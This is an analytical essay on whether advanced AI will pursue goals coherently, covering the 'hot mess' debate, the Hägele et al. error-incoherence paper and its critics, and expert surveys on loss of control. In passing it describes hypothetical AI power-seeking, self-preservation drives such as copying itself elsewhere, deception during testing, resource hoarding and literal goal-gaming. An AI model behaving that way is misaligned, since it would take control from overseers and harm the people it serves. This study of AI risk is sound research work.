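Jakub's more substantial objection was that the risk argument doesn't need supercoherence. Sohl-Dickstein's sorters had ranked Congress among the least coherent institutions. Jakub asked readers to imagine giving Congress, or a person picked at random, the power to achieve almost anything. He thought either would seek useful sub-goals effectively despite being a mess, and concluded that an agent needs to be only somewhat coherent for instrumental convergence to apply.

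Langosco made a similar point by asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings. People are inconsistent, but they build helicopters and roads, which would hardly appear by accident. He argued that the worry about misalignment is that systems will pursue objectives at all, even if those objectives aren't simple or single-minded. Yet he also predicted that general AI systems would eventually stop making mistakes that humans can exploit, such as failing to notice that a programmer could switch them off. So he rejected the label of supercoherence, but his prediction about exploitable mistakes matches part of the near-perfect executor view.

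A long reply, apparently by the pseudonymous essayist gwern, rewrote Sohl-Dickstein's argument from the point of view of an amoeba. By the exercise's standards, people are far less coherent than amoebas, yet they kill amoebas in huge numbers with soap and bleach, mostly without noticing. If people's incoherence doesn't protect amoebas, it is unclear why a much more powerful AI's incoherence would protect people. Defending the argument would require showing that incoherence grows fast enough to cancel the growth in power.

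Sohl-Dickstein had already conceded much of this. Near the end of his post he wrote that the capability a system actually brings to bear on a goal is roughly

effective capability = total capability × share applied coherently

Suppose one system has a total capability of 10 and applies 80 per cent of it coherently, for an effective capability of 8. Another has a total capability of 100 and applies only 30 per cent coherently, for an effective capability of 30. The second system is much messier but nearly four times as effective. The commenter who rejected his premise also proposed multiplying capability by coherence, called the result the "general competence factor", and argued that developers select for it and not for intelligence alone. An AI that constantly undermines itself will struggle to attract customers as well as to take over the world.

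The two sides disagreed less about the danger than the tone of the exchange suggests. Sohl-Dickstein doubted that AI would be supercoherent, but according to Jakub, he later said on Twitter that people losing control of a collection of hot messes was a worryingly plausible scenario.

### Can a denial refute "most"?

A handful of denials would refute a claim about all work on misalignment, but Sohl-Dickstein's claim was about most of it. Suppose that 60 out of 100 papers on misalignment rely on a supercoherent AI and 40 do not. His claim is then correct, even though the researchers who wrote the other 40 can truthfully say that it doesn't describe them. They are also more likely to reply, because researchers who do assume supercoherence have nothing to correct.

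His claim was about unstated assumptions, which makes denials even weaker evidence against it. Researchers who know what they believe about AI may still not notice what their arguments take for granted.

The objections to his logic are stronger. Sohl-Dickstein had no count to support "most". He inferred it from the claim that the argument for catastrophe needs supercoherence, so anyone making the argument must be assuming it. If a somewhat coherent AI is dangerous enough for the argument to work, that inference fails, and he would have to show that researchers assume more coherence than they need. Some have done so, as in Bostrom's paperclip scenario, which depends on an agent that pursues one goal relentlessly. But Carlsmith, who wrote one of the more careful statements of the argument available in 2023, explicitly declined to assume that a planning system maximises anything.

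The sceptics' case was also incomplete, because an argument can work without supercoherence even if its supporters expect supercoherence. One participant in the LessWrong discussion admitted to expecting "very intelligent and coherent AGIs" and said this made the post hard to engage with. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can.) This reader expected coherence to emerge only at fairly high levels of intelligence, and so thought that no experiment on existing systems could address the disagreement.

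Someone could check the claim by sampling papers at random and judging whether each one's conclusion would still hold if the AI were only as coherent as a person. If 120 out of 200 papers failed that test, the estimated share would be 60 per cent, give or take about seven points. Nobody in the exchange tried this. The test would measure what researchers assume in their papers, which can differ from what they expect.

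### From rankings to measurements

Sohl-Dickstein returned to the subject as a co-author of *The Hot Mess of AI*. By then he worked at the AI company Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. Hägele and colleagues measured coherence through repeated trials instead of relying on opinions. They usually gave a model each question at least 30 times and calculated its error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance between attempts rather than consistent bias.

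Their coding task shows how the measure works. A unit test is an automatic check that a piece of code does its job, and the score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The target is always 1. If a model passes a particular test in a share *p* of its attempts, then

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

A model that passes the test 99 times in 100 therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, while a model that fails every time scores 0. A very accurate model can get a high incoherence score because its rare failures are scattered.

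The measure is still useful for comparing models that make equally few mistakes. A model that fails only one test, but fails it every time, scores 0. If that test checks whether the code respects a spending limit, the difference between this model and an equally accurate one with a different score could matter a great deal.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding problems and questions about safety. They describe the models as frontier models at the time of the research, in summer 2025. Their most robust finding was that variance made up a larger share of a model's error the longer it reasoned or the more actions it took. The formula for this share, called error-incoherence, doesn't guarantee that result. For a single coding test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a harder test would lower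 it if nothing else changed.

Hard questions tend to produce long reasoning, so the pattern might reflect difficulty rather than length. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those longer and those shorter than the median. The longer attempts had more incoherent errors, although average accuracy was similar in the two groups. Differences between questions therefore can't be the whole explanation. The comparison doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since a model may also reason for longer because it has already gone wrong.

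Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their error-incoherence was lower on easy questions and higher on the hardest ones, though the researchers described the rise as noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As network size increased, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (inconsistent error).

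When Hägele and colleagues averaged E answers from o4-mini to the same question, variance fell in proportion to 1/E and bias stayed the same. If a model started with a bias² of 0.02 and a variance of 0.08, its error-incoherence would be 0.8. Averaging 16 answers would cut the variance to 0.005 and the error-incoherence to 0.2, so the remaining mistakes would mostly be consistent ones. The researchers note that this is impractical for many actions in the world, because an AI usually can't repeat an action such as deleting a file and average the results.

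They concluded that when advanced AI fails at complex work, the failures will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

They made an exception for badly chosen training objectives. Their tasks had clear right answers, which left little room for the objective to be wrong. Where it is wrong, they worry that the resulting error will come to dominate as more capable models eliminate other errors. The result would be a near-perfect executor that consistently and accurately pursues the wrong goal.

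### The critics and the revisions

LessWrong user RobertM published *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) soon after the paper appeared. RobertM mainly objected that the researchers defined "incoherence" technically but then drew conclusions as if the word had its everyday meaning. Under the technical definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent, while a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost entirely incoherent, even though it almost never errs. RobertM asked why anyone should find the second model reassuring.

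RobertM also thought the paper confused inability with a wrong goal. In the bowl experiment, the smallest networks drifted consistently off target because they were weak. This counted as bias, but it was not evidence that they were pursuing a different goal. In RobertM's view, the paper also largely assumed away deceptive AI, which would behave well during tests and pursue its own goal later.

RobertM cited results on model size from another family of models, Gemma 3. The larger models' errors were less incoherent on four of five groups of questions, and slightly more incoherent only on the hardest group. This fits the paper's statement that the effect of size depends on the experiment, and gives little support to a general rule that smarter systems are messier.

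RobertM called it "unserious" to present the 2023 rankings as a separate line of evidence beside the experiments. The paper relies on them for one of three settings in which more intelligent systems seemed more incoherent. The accompanying blog post says Sohl-Dickstein "surveyed experts", which overstates the exercise, since he asked 14 acquaintances and only six of them judged coherence. He was much more candid about its limits in his original post.

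*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* (2026) set aside the dispute about definitions and argued that the experiments didn't establish the conclusion. It focused on the main experiment, which groups questions by how much reasoning they elicited. Comparing attempts at the same question partly answers this objection but doesn't establish the direction of causation.

One of the paper's authors replied to RobertM, agreed with some of the criticisms and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the measure. The author also listed two other things "coherence" might mean that the paper hadn't studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with one another. The second omission is serious because an AI might try to hoard money in one attempt and computer chips in the next, pursuing each goal consistently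 from start to finish. Comparing the attempts would show high variance, but any one of them could be dangerous.

Hägele and colleagues then changed the name of their measure from "incoherence", used in the version listed for the machine learning conference ICLR, to "error-incoherence". In the blog post, they replaced a heading that scale "doesn't imply supercoherence" with a narrower statement about errors. Sohl-Dickstein admitted that parts of the blog post had been sloppy and took the blame. He regretted that they had written it much more hastily than the paper, since more people would probably read the post. In the paper's abstract, they still predict that future AIs will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

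In the same reply, Sohl-Dickstein said that he and his colleagues expect smarter models to act more like optimisers of the outcomes they were trained to achieve. He sees the form of the remaining failures as an open question. A survey that recorded Sohl-Dickstein, the researcher best known for the hot mess theory, only as doubting coherence would miss his expectation that AI will get better at pursuing its trained goals.

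The paper also attributes the assumption more carefully than the 2023 post did. Its introduction says that one particular scenario, in which a superhuman AI competently pursues the wrong goal, assumes a coherent optimiser. Readers can check that by examining the scenario, whereas checking a claim about "most work" requires a sample of the work. Sohl-Dickstein's original impression found some support among his critics' allies. One commenter on RobertM's post was more than 98 per cent confident that building AGI soon would be the greatest tragedy in history so far, yet thought that many LessWrong users were probably mistaken in picturing AI systems as ever better pursuers of some goal. This was an informed reader's impression of one forum and, like Sohl-Dickstein's, was not based on a count.

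## What the largest surveys of AI authors asked about capability and control

Nobody in the "hot mess" exchange surveyed opinions, but AI Impacts has done so since 2016. Its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) covers what people who publish AI research expect from the technology. No question in the published rounds is directly about whether advanced AI will be a near-perfect executor of its goals. Several cover one part of that view, but none of the answers fully supports the conclusion a reader might want to draw.

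The latest ESPAI round took place in 2024, but its results do not seem to be out. In October 2025, *FAQ* (Grace, 2025), a post about the survey's methods, described them as "coming soon". The following April, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still used ESPAI forecasts from 2022 and 2023. The most recent detailed answers therefore date from October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. ESPAI is also no longer the largest survey of its kind. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports answers from over 4,000 researchers, but the survey asked what worried them most, which has less to do with capability and control.

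### Who answered, and which questions they saw

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report their 2022 and 2023 surveys together. In 2022 they invited a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 took part. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to every author whose address they could find; 2,778 people took part, 15 per cent of those they reached. Authors from the new venues gave much the same answers as authors from the original two.

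The respondents had recently published AI research of various kinds, and few specialise in the risks of AI. Only about one in ten said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

The typical respondent spent 16 minutes on the survey, too little time to answer every question, so each person got a random selection. According to Grace, most questions went to between 5 and 50 per cent of respondents. The people who answered a given question are therefore a random sample of everyone who took part, but the smaller samples make the results less precise. A percentage based on 1,300 answers has a margin of error of up to about three points, and one based on 650 answers has a margin of up to about four. These margins cover only the error from assigning questions at random.

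The random selection also means that two questions may have gone to different people, so nobody can check whether people who gave one answer also tended to give the other. If 50 per cent of one group agree with one statement and 50 per cent of another group agree with a second, the share who would agree with both could be anything from zero to 50 per cent.

### Russell's genie

About half of the 2023 respondents read a summary of Russell's argument that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for, not what they want. AI Impacts' results page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, reproduces the text. The summary starts with the source of the danger, "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", then gives Russell's two premises, on human values and the pursuit of resources, and ends with the story of the genie in the lamp.

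The first question was "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" Of the 1,322 people who answered, 13 per cent said the problem was among the most important in the field, 41 per cent said it was very important and 32 per cent moderately important. Nine per cent thought it was unimportant, and 5 per cent did not think it was a real problem.

Respondents were judging the importance of a problem, which depends on how bad it would be as well as how likely it is. Some of the 54 per cent of AI authors may therefore have considered the problem important without expecting machines like Russell's genie.

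A respondent who agrees that human values are hard to write down, but doubts that capable systems will gather resources, can still say that Russell has pointed at an important problem. The problem also doesn't require a very good optimiser. The mediocre pump controller that ran for six hours a day still lowered the pond, so a researcher who expects only mediocre controllers has reason to worry about their objectives.

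The opposite mistake is also possible. A respondent who shares Barak's hopes might expect extremely capable machines that reliably do what people mean, which is close to a near-perfect executor, yet call Russell's problem unimportant because she thinks developers will solve it.

Suppose 54 out of 100 respondents call the problem at least very important. That result would be the same whether 30, 54 or none of the 100 expect near-perfect executors. The total would be 30 if 10 of the 54 expect them and 20 of the other 46 do too, because they trust developers to build obedient machines. It would be 54 if all of the 54 and none of the other 46 expect them.

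The other two questions about Russell's argument asked respondents to compare his problem with other problems in AI. 31 per cent thought it more valuable to work on today, 30 per cent less valuable and 39 per cent about the same, but 57 per cent thought it harder or much harder. Many may see it as a serious difficulty with later systems but not with today's, or may doubt that anyone can make much progress on it yet. In either case, they were mainly rating the difficulty of giving a machine the right goal, which is separate from how well the machine will then pursue it.

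In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) headed the results for this item with a question about how worthy and hard "the alignment problem" is. In the journal version, they call the item Russell's description of a key concern with highly advanced AI. The later label is more accurate, because respondents reacted to one argument about alignment, as Russell worded it.

Answers to another question give a further reason not to read the 54 per cent as agreement with a forecast. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55 per cent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The question doesn't specify whose concerns, and many respondents may have been thinking of the general public. Still, many AI authors seem to take Russell's problem seriously while thinking that much of the alarm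 about AI is mistaken.

### Eleven traits of AI in 2043

The 2023 survey also asked what future AI systems will be like. These questions bear more directly on the view that advanced AI will execute its goals almost perfectly than a question about importance does. About 650 respondents judged how likely it was that at least some of the leading AI systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Grace and colleagues report that 82 per cent thought it likely or very likely that some systems would "find unexpected ways to achieve goals". The figure was 81 per cent for being able to talk like a human expert on most topics and 69 per cent for frequently behaving in ways that surprise people. The median answer was below an even chance for only one trait, taking actions to attain power.

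The 82 per cent looks like strong support for the idea of AI as a resourceful pursuer of goals. Much of its strength comes from the words "at least some". Suppose there are 20 state-of-the-art systems in 2043, and a respondent thinks each has a 10 per cent chance of having a certain trait. If the chances are independent, then

chance that at least one system has the trait = 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

This respondent should answer "likely" even though she expects about 18 of the 20 systems to lack the trait. Leading systems tend to resemble one another, so the chances would not be independent, and the correct answer would lie between 10 and 88 per cent. Even so, a high figure for "at least some" systems is weak evidence of what respondents expect of a typical one.

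The same wording makes a low answer more informative. A 40 per cent chance that at least one of 20 independent systems will take actions to attain power implies a chance of only about 2.5 per cent for each system. The median respondent put the chance that even a few leading systems would do this by 2043 below 50 per cent. That fits poorly with Russell's second premise, that any sufficiently capable system will want more resources. Respondents may have rejected the premise, expected developers to prevent such behaviour, or thought that systems in 2043 would not be capable enough for it to apply.

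Another group of 912 respondents considered typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028, and 61 per cent of them thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. The median answer was "unlikely". On the related question of whether at least some systems in 2043 "can be trusted to accurately explain their actions", the median answer was an even chance. The survey can't show whether the difference comes from fifteen years of expected progress or from asking about some systems instead of typical ones.

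The traits also leave unclear what kind of machine respondents had in mind. Suppose a hospital asks an AI to shorten its waiting list. The AI might discover that moving one clinic to the evening frees six operating slots a week, or it might remove every patient who misses a phone call. Both are unexpected ways to achieve the goal, but only the second takes a badly worded goal literally.

Surprising behaviour is more ambiguous still. An AI could surprise people because it is a near-perfect executor whose moves, like a chess champion's, make sense only later, or because it is a hot mess that wanders off the task. The same group judged all the traits, so about half or more of them (82 + 69 − 100 = 51%) must have expected both unexpected solutions and frequent surprises. Those answers are compatible with both Sohl-Dickstein's view and Omohundro's.

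Respondents also disagreed a good deal. No more than 55 per cent chose "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any trait.

### Wrong goals as a worry

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Two of the scenarios mention wrong goals directly. In one, a powerful AI system whose goals are not set right causes a catastrophe. In the other, AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce people's role in making decisions.

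For each of the eleven scenarios, more than 30 per cent of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. False information, such as deepfakes, came first, with 86 per cent expressing that much concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion, with 79 per cent. The two scenarios about wrong goals ranked seventh and tenth by level of concern.

This ranking doesn't necessarily mean that AI authors think powerful systems with wrong goals are unlikely. As the researchers point out, a scenario can be concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. A 2 per cent chance of a million deaths and a 50 per cent chance of 40,000 deaths have the same expected toll of 20,000, so two respondents could be equally concerned about these risks while making very different forecasts.

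The two scenarios describe systems that are already powerful, which makes the answers even harder to interpret. A respondent may be unconcerned because she doubts that such systems will exist within thirty years, because she trusts people to set their goals well, or because a reduced role for humans in decisions doesn't sound terrible to her. Only the first reason reflects doubt about AI's capability. An extremely concerned respondent may not expect near-perfect execution either, since on both Carlsmith's argument and Barnett and Gillen's, an imperfect AI could do great harm.

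### Better and cheaper than people

ESPAI's best-known question is only about capability. It concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to ignore tasks in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They also had to consider whether such machines would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

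In 2023, the combined forecast of 1,714 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. A year earlier, the date for a 50 per cent chance had been 2060, which shows how quickly such opinions can change. The HLMI answers leave little doubt that many AI authors take the possibility of extremely capable machines seriously, although a different wording of what looks like the same milestone produced a much later date.

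HLMI nevertheless falls well short of near-perfect execution, because its standard is the human worker. If pharmacists make 10 mistakes in every 10,000 prescriptions, a cheaper machine that makes 8 meets that standard. Where people perform badly, as in predicting wars or picking shares, a machine can beat them and still be wrong much of the time.

The definition also refers to machines in the plural, so a world with one excellent machine for each job would satisfy it, even if none of them had a goal beyond its own job. Grace's house-tidying machine, with its enormous stock of reflexes, could be one of these machines. A researcher can therefore expect HLMI without expecting any machine to be coherent in the sense that matters for the view.

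In a follow-up question, 282 respondents assumed that HLMI will exist at some point and estimated the chance that machine intelligence would then become vastly better than humans at all professions. The median estimate was 10 per cent within two years of HLMI and 60 per cent within thirty years. However, AI Impacts defined "vastly better" as either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so an AI lawyer that made as many mistakes as a human one would count if it cost a thousandth as much.

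Another 299 respondents judged an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. Of these, 29 per cent thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, and 47 per cent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The argument concerns only the pace of progress and does not address Omohundro's prediction that self-improving machines would remove their own inconsistencies, which matters more for near-perfect execution.

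Respondents judged the eleven traits for AI in 2043, four years before the date by which the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance of arriving. Many may therefore have been picturing systems that still couldn't do everything people can. Their doubts about AI seeking power by 2043 may not extend to the more advanced systems that Russell and Bostrom had in mind.

### The control question

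Near the end of the survey, respondents gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". There were three versions of the question, and nobody saw more than one. Grace and colleagues give these results for 2023:

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
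| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The last version is the closest that ESPAI comes to a question about loss of control, and its result is odd. If people's inability to control advanced AI causes a catastrophe, then AI advances have caused that catastrophe. But AI advances could also cause one in other ways. For example, a terrorist group might use a perfectly obedient AI to design a virus. For any one person, then,

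chance of catastrophe from AI = chance through inability to control it + chance in all other ways

The general question covers every route, including the one in the control question. Someone who gives 4 per cent to that route and 3 per cent to all the others should therefore answer 7 per cent to the general question. Her answer to the control question can equal her general answer if she thinks no other route is possible, but it can't be higher. Yet the median answer to the control question was twice the median answer to the general one.

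Each respondent answered only one version, assigned at random, so no individual contradicted herself. But if every respondent would have given the control question a probability no higher than the general one, the median for the whole group could not be higher either. The higher median for the control question must therefore come either from chance in who received which version or from people giving answers inconsistent with how the two events are related.

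The difference of 3.2 percentage points between the means is unlikely to be due to chance. It is about 2.7 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1 per cent of the time. The 2022 round had the same reversal, with medians of 10 and 5 per cent and means of 20.5 and 15.7 per cent, though only about 150 people answered each version.

The medians, however, make the reversal look bigger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, so a small change in the share of respondents giving higher answers can double the median. In the general version, 47 per cent of respondents answered at least 10 per cent, and the median was 5 per cent. In the control version, 51 per cent did, and the median was 10 per cent.

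One possible cause is that naming a mechanism makes a catastrophe easier to imagine. People sometimes rate a detailed story as more probable than a more general one that includes it, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. Another possibility is that some respondents took the inability to control AI as given. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that people will be unable to control advanced AI, and a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if so. The correct answer is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 per cent, but if she reads the question as asking for the chance of catastrophe once control has failed, she will answer 40 per cent. The survey results don't show how many respondents made either mistake.

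Respondents gave a lower mean probability to a catastrophe within 100 years than to one at any time, as they should, because the first is a narrower event. Grace concludes from these questions only that the median AI author gives at least a 5 per cent chance to something like extinction from AI. The reversal doesn't affect that conclusion, because all three medians are at least 5 per cent. But it does make the answers a poor guide to how much of the danger respondents attribute to loss of control, because subtracting the loss-of-control median from the overall median would leave minus 5 per cent for every other cause of catastrophe.

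The control question doesn't specify why people might fail to control AI, so even consistent answers wouldn't test the near-perfect executor view. A respondent could count a machine that skilfully pursues a wrong goal, or many erratic machines that people had come to depend on, which Sohl-Dickstein reportedly considered a worrying possibility. A researcher who was certain that AI would be a near-perfect, obedient executor could answer zero.

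The median of 10 per cent means that about half of the respondents gave a probability of 10 per cent or more, not that 10 per cent of AI authors expect loss of control. Most of those who gave 10 per cent or more may still have thought the outcome unlikely. A question that went to everyone gives a better idea of how many considered catastrophe probable. Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist and divided 100 per cent among five kinds of long-run outcome. According to Grace and colleagues, only one in ten gave at least 25 per cent to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, so no more than a tenth can have thought such an outcome more likely than not.

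### The items beside the view

ESPAI covers capability better than it covers any other part of the view. None of the items in the table measures coherence, and only the HLMI item sets a standard for errors, which is human performance.

| Item, 2023 round | Part of the view it touches | Result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of Russell's problem | Literal pursuit | 54% very important or among the most important | A problem can be important and unlikely |
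| Difficulty of Russell's problem | Whether AI will have the right goal | 57% harder or much harder than other problems | Concerns choosing the goal, not carrying it out |
| Some AI in 2043 finds unexpected ways to achieve goals | Capability; perhaps literal pursuit | 82% likely or very likely | One or two systems would be enough |
| Some AI in 2043 often surprises people | Capability, or a lack of coherence | 69% likely or very likely | Fits both a skilled executor and a muddled one |
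| Some AI in 2043 takes actions to attain power | Instrumental convergence | Median below an even chance | Systems in 2043 may fall short of HLMI |
| Two scenarios about wrong goals | Capable pursuit of a wrong goal | Seventh and tenth of eleven by concern | Mixes how likely a scenario is with how bad |
| HLMI | Capability; errors relative to people | 50% chance by 2047 | Many separate machines, with human-level errors, would qualify |
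| AI vastly better than people 30 years after HLMI | Capability | Median 60% | "Vastly cheaper" is enough |
| Catastrophe from inability to control AI | Loss of control | Median 10%, against 5% for AI advances in general | Gives no reason for the failure, and the answers are inconsistent |

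## Surveys that asked whether AI will be a tool, an agent or a worry

ESPAI's respondents mostly gave dates, probabilities and levels of concern. Other researchers have asked people in the field what kind of thing advanced AI will be, or simply what worries them about it. The survey that comes closest to the near-perfect executor view is also one of the smallest. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people whether future AIs will have goals of their own, whether people can always switch AIs off, and whether advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

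### Nine statements about AI

Severin Field ran the survey during a research fellowship in Cambridge. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from his fellowship. Those from the fellowship make up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

Field took his statements from 42 interviews in which Vael Gates had asked AI experts what they thought of the standard arguments for existential risk. He used a language model to extract the experts' objections, then reworded the nine leading ones. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of the nine are most relevant here.

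| Statement, shortened | Agree | Safety researchers, mean | Academics, mean | Industry, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
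| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Even if the roughly 100 respondents were a random sample of the field, each percentage would have a margin of error of about ten points. The figures for safety researchers are much less reliable. Every average in that column is a whole number divided by seven (1.29 is 9 ÷ 7, for example), so the column probably describes seven people. But those seven can't account for the 51 per cent who expect self-preservation drives, because academics and people in industry gave that statement nearly the same average rating.

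Field concluded that AI experts hold one of two worldviews. Those who see "AI as a controllable tool" think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those who see "AI as an uncontrollable agent" think that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

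His evidence shows that answers to certain statements are correlated, but not that people fall into two camps. He linked two statements if the correlation between people's answers was at least 0.25. At that level, the answers to one statement account for only about 6 per cent (0.25²) of the variation in answers to the other. Many respondents also agreed with statements from both sides. 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20 per cent (43 + 77 − 100) must have agreed with both.

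### A good tool or a bad one

Neither view says how well the AI will carry out its goals. A tool can be excellent or unreliable, and so can an agent.

| | Executes its goals well | Executes its goals badly |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable tool | Barak's obedient machine | A coding assistant that deletes the wrong files |
| Uncontrollable agent | Bostrom's paperclip maker | An AI that wants to survive but keeps undermining its own plans |

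Both near-perfect executors are in the left-hand column, but Field's statements separate the top row from the bottom. So a respondent who agrees that AIs will be tools "without their own goals" might be picturing a machine that flawlessly carries out any goal people give it, or a chatbot that keeps making things up.

The statement about turning AIs off has a similar problem. Someone could reject it because she expects a cunning AI to resist, or because a hospital can't easily switch off the system that runs its intensive care unit, even if that system follows instructions. An AI with a drive for self-preservation also might not be good at preserving itself. For example, it might try to copy itself to another computer but use the wrong address.

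One respondent wrote that large language models "are non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives" and that they lack the depth and reasoning needed to produce new knowledge. The doubt about agency is separate from the doubt about capability, and only the first fits one of Field's clusters.

### Who had heard of instrumental convergence?

Field also asked how familiar respondents were with several ideas from AI safety. His abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but his results don't support that. Respondents chose from five options, which he reports in groups:

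| Familiarity with instrumental convergence | Share |
|---|---|
| "Never heard of it" or "heard of it" | 63% |
| "Know a little" | 16% |
| "Know a fair amount" or "know it well" | 21% |

The 16 per cent is 100 minus Field's other two figures. So at least 37 per cent had heard of the term, and the true figure is higher if anyone in the top row chose "heard of it". The 21 per cent counts only people who said they knew the idea fairly well.

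Some respondents accepted something like instrumental convergence without knowing the term well. Of the sample, 51 per cent expected self-preservation drives but only 37 per cent knew even a little about instrumental convergence, so at least 14 per cent expected such drives and had at most heard of the term.

Field suggests that doubts about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Among people who knew instrumental convergence fairly well, 29 per cent thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But only about 23 of the 111 respondents (21 per cent) knew the concept that well, so the 29 per cent represents about seven people. The cause could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

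Field's experiment gives his explanation little support. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings: Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*, two other warnings about technology, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents found Russell's argument the most convincing, but their opinions barely changed after any of the readings. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per reading, so Field could have detected only a large effect. Reading one text for a few minutes also falls well short of knowing a subject. Still, many respondents seem to have kept their opinion after reading an argument for AI risk.

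### One worry each

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) let researchers describe their concerns in their own words. *What are AI researchers worried about?* analyses 4,260 responses from researchers who had recently published AI papers, about 4 per cent of those invited. The survey ran in June and July 2024, and the paper was published in March 2026.

Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the researchers sorted 3,718 answers by hand into about 50 categories, giving each answer up to three. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent, or about 126 people. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0 per cent, the same share as performance, which covers false statements and other limits on accuracy.

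The tie between researchers who fear AI that pursues the wrong goal and those who fear AI that makes mistakes doesn't show whether researchers expect near-perfect execution. A researcher who expects constant errors may worry more about unemployment, and one who expects a near-perfect executor may worry most about who will own it. The largest category is also ambiguous. A near-perfect executor would be more useful to a criminal than an erratic machine, but one respondent in that category was worried about people using "way more 'stupid' AI" for their own benefit.

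An open question about one worry shows what comes to mind first, without a list that could draw attention to dangers respondents would never have mentioned. But the answers cover only each person's top worry. If 100 researchers all considered existential risk the second most worrying thing about AI, none of them would name it. The question also sets no time frame, so respondents have to weigh a danger they expect in 2050 against deepfakes that are already causing harm.

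The size of each share depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the answers. With 50 categories, the average category received 2.7 per cent, so existential risk was slightly more common than the average worry. O'Donovan and colleagues also had separate categories for advanced AI (2.0 per cent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0). Adding these to existential risk and to alignment and control gives up to 12 per cent, more than any single category in the survey. The total could be lower, because some answers may have been in more than one of the five. Combining categories also raises the share for other worries. Nearly a quarter of respondents mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

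### Do researchers think AI is normal?

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. They borrow the phrase from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They also describe the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to AI safety researchers' attention to long-term, speculative dangers.

Respondents wrote far more often about what people will do with AI than about what AI might do by itself, and 87 per cent thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. If most of them expected a machine to seize control, they would probably have answered differently.

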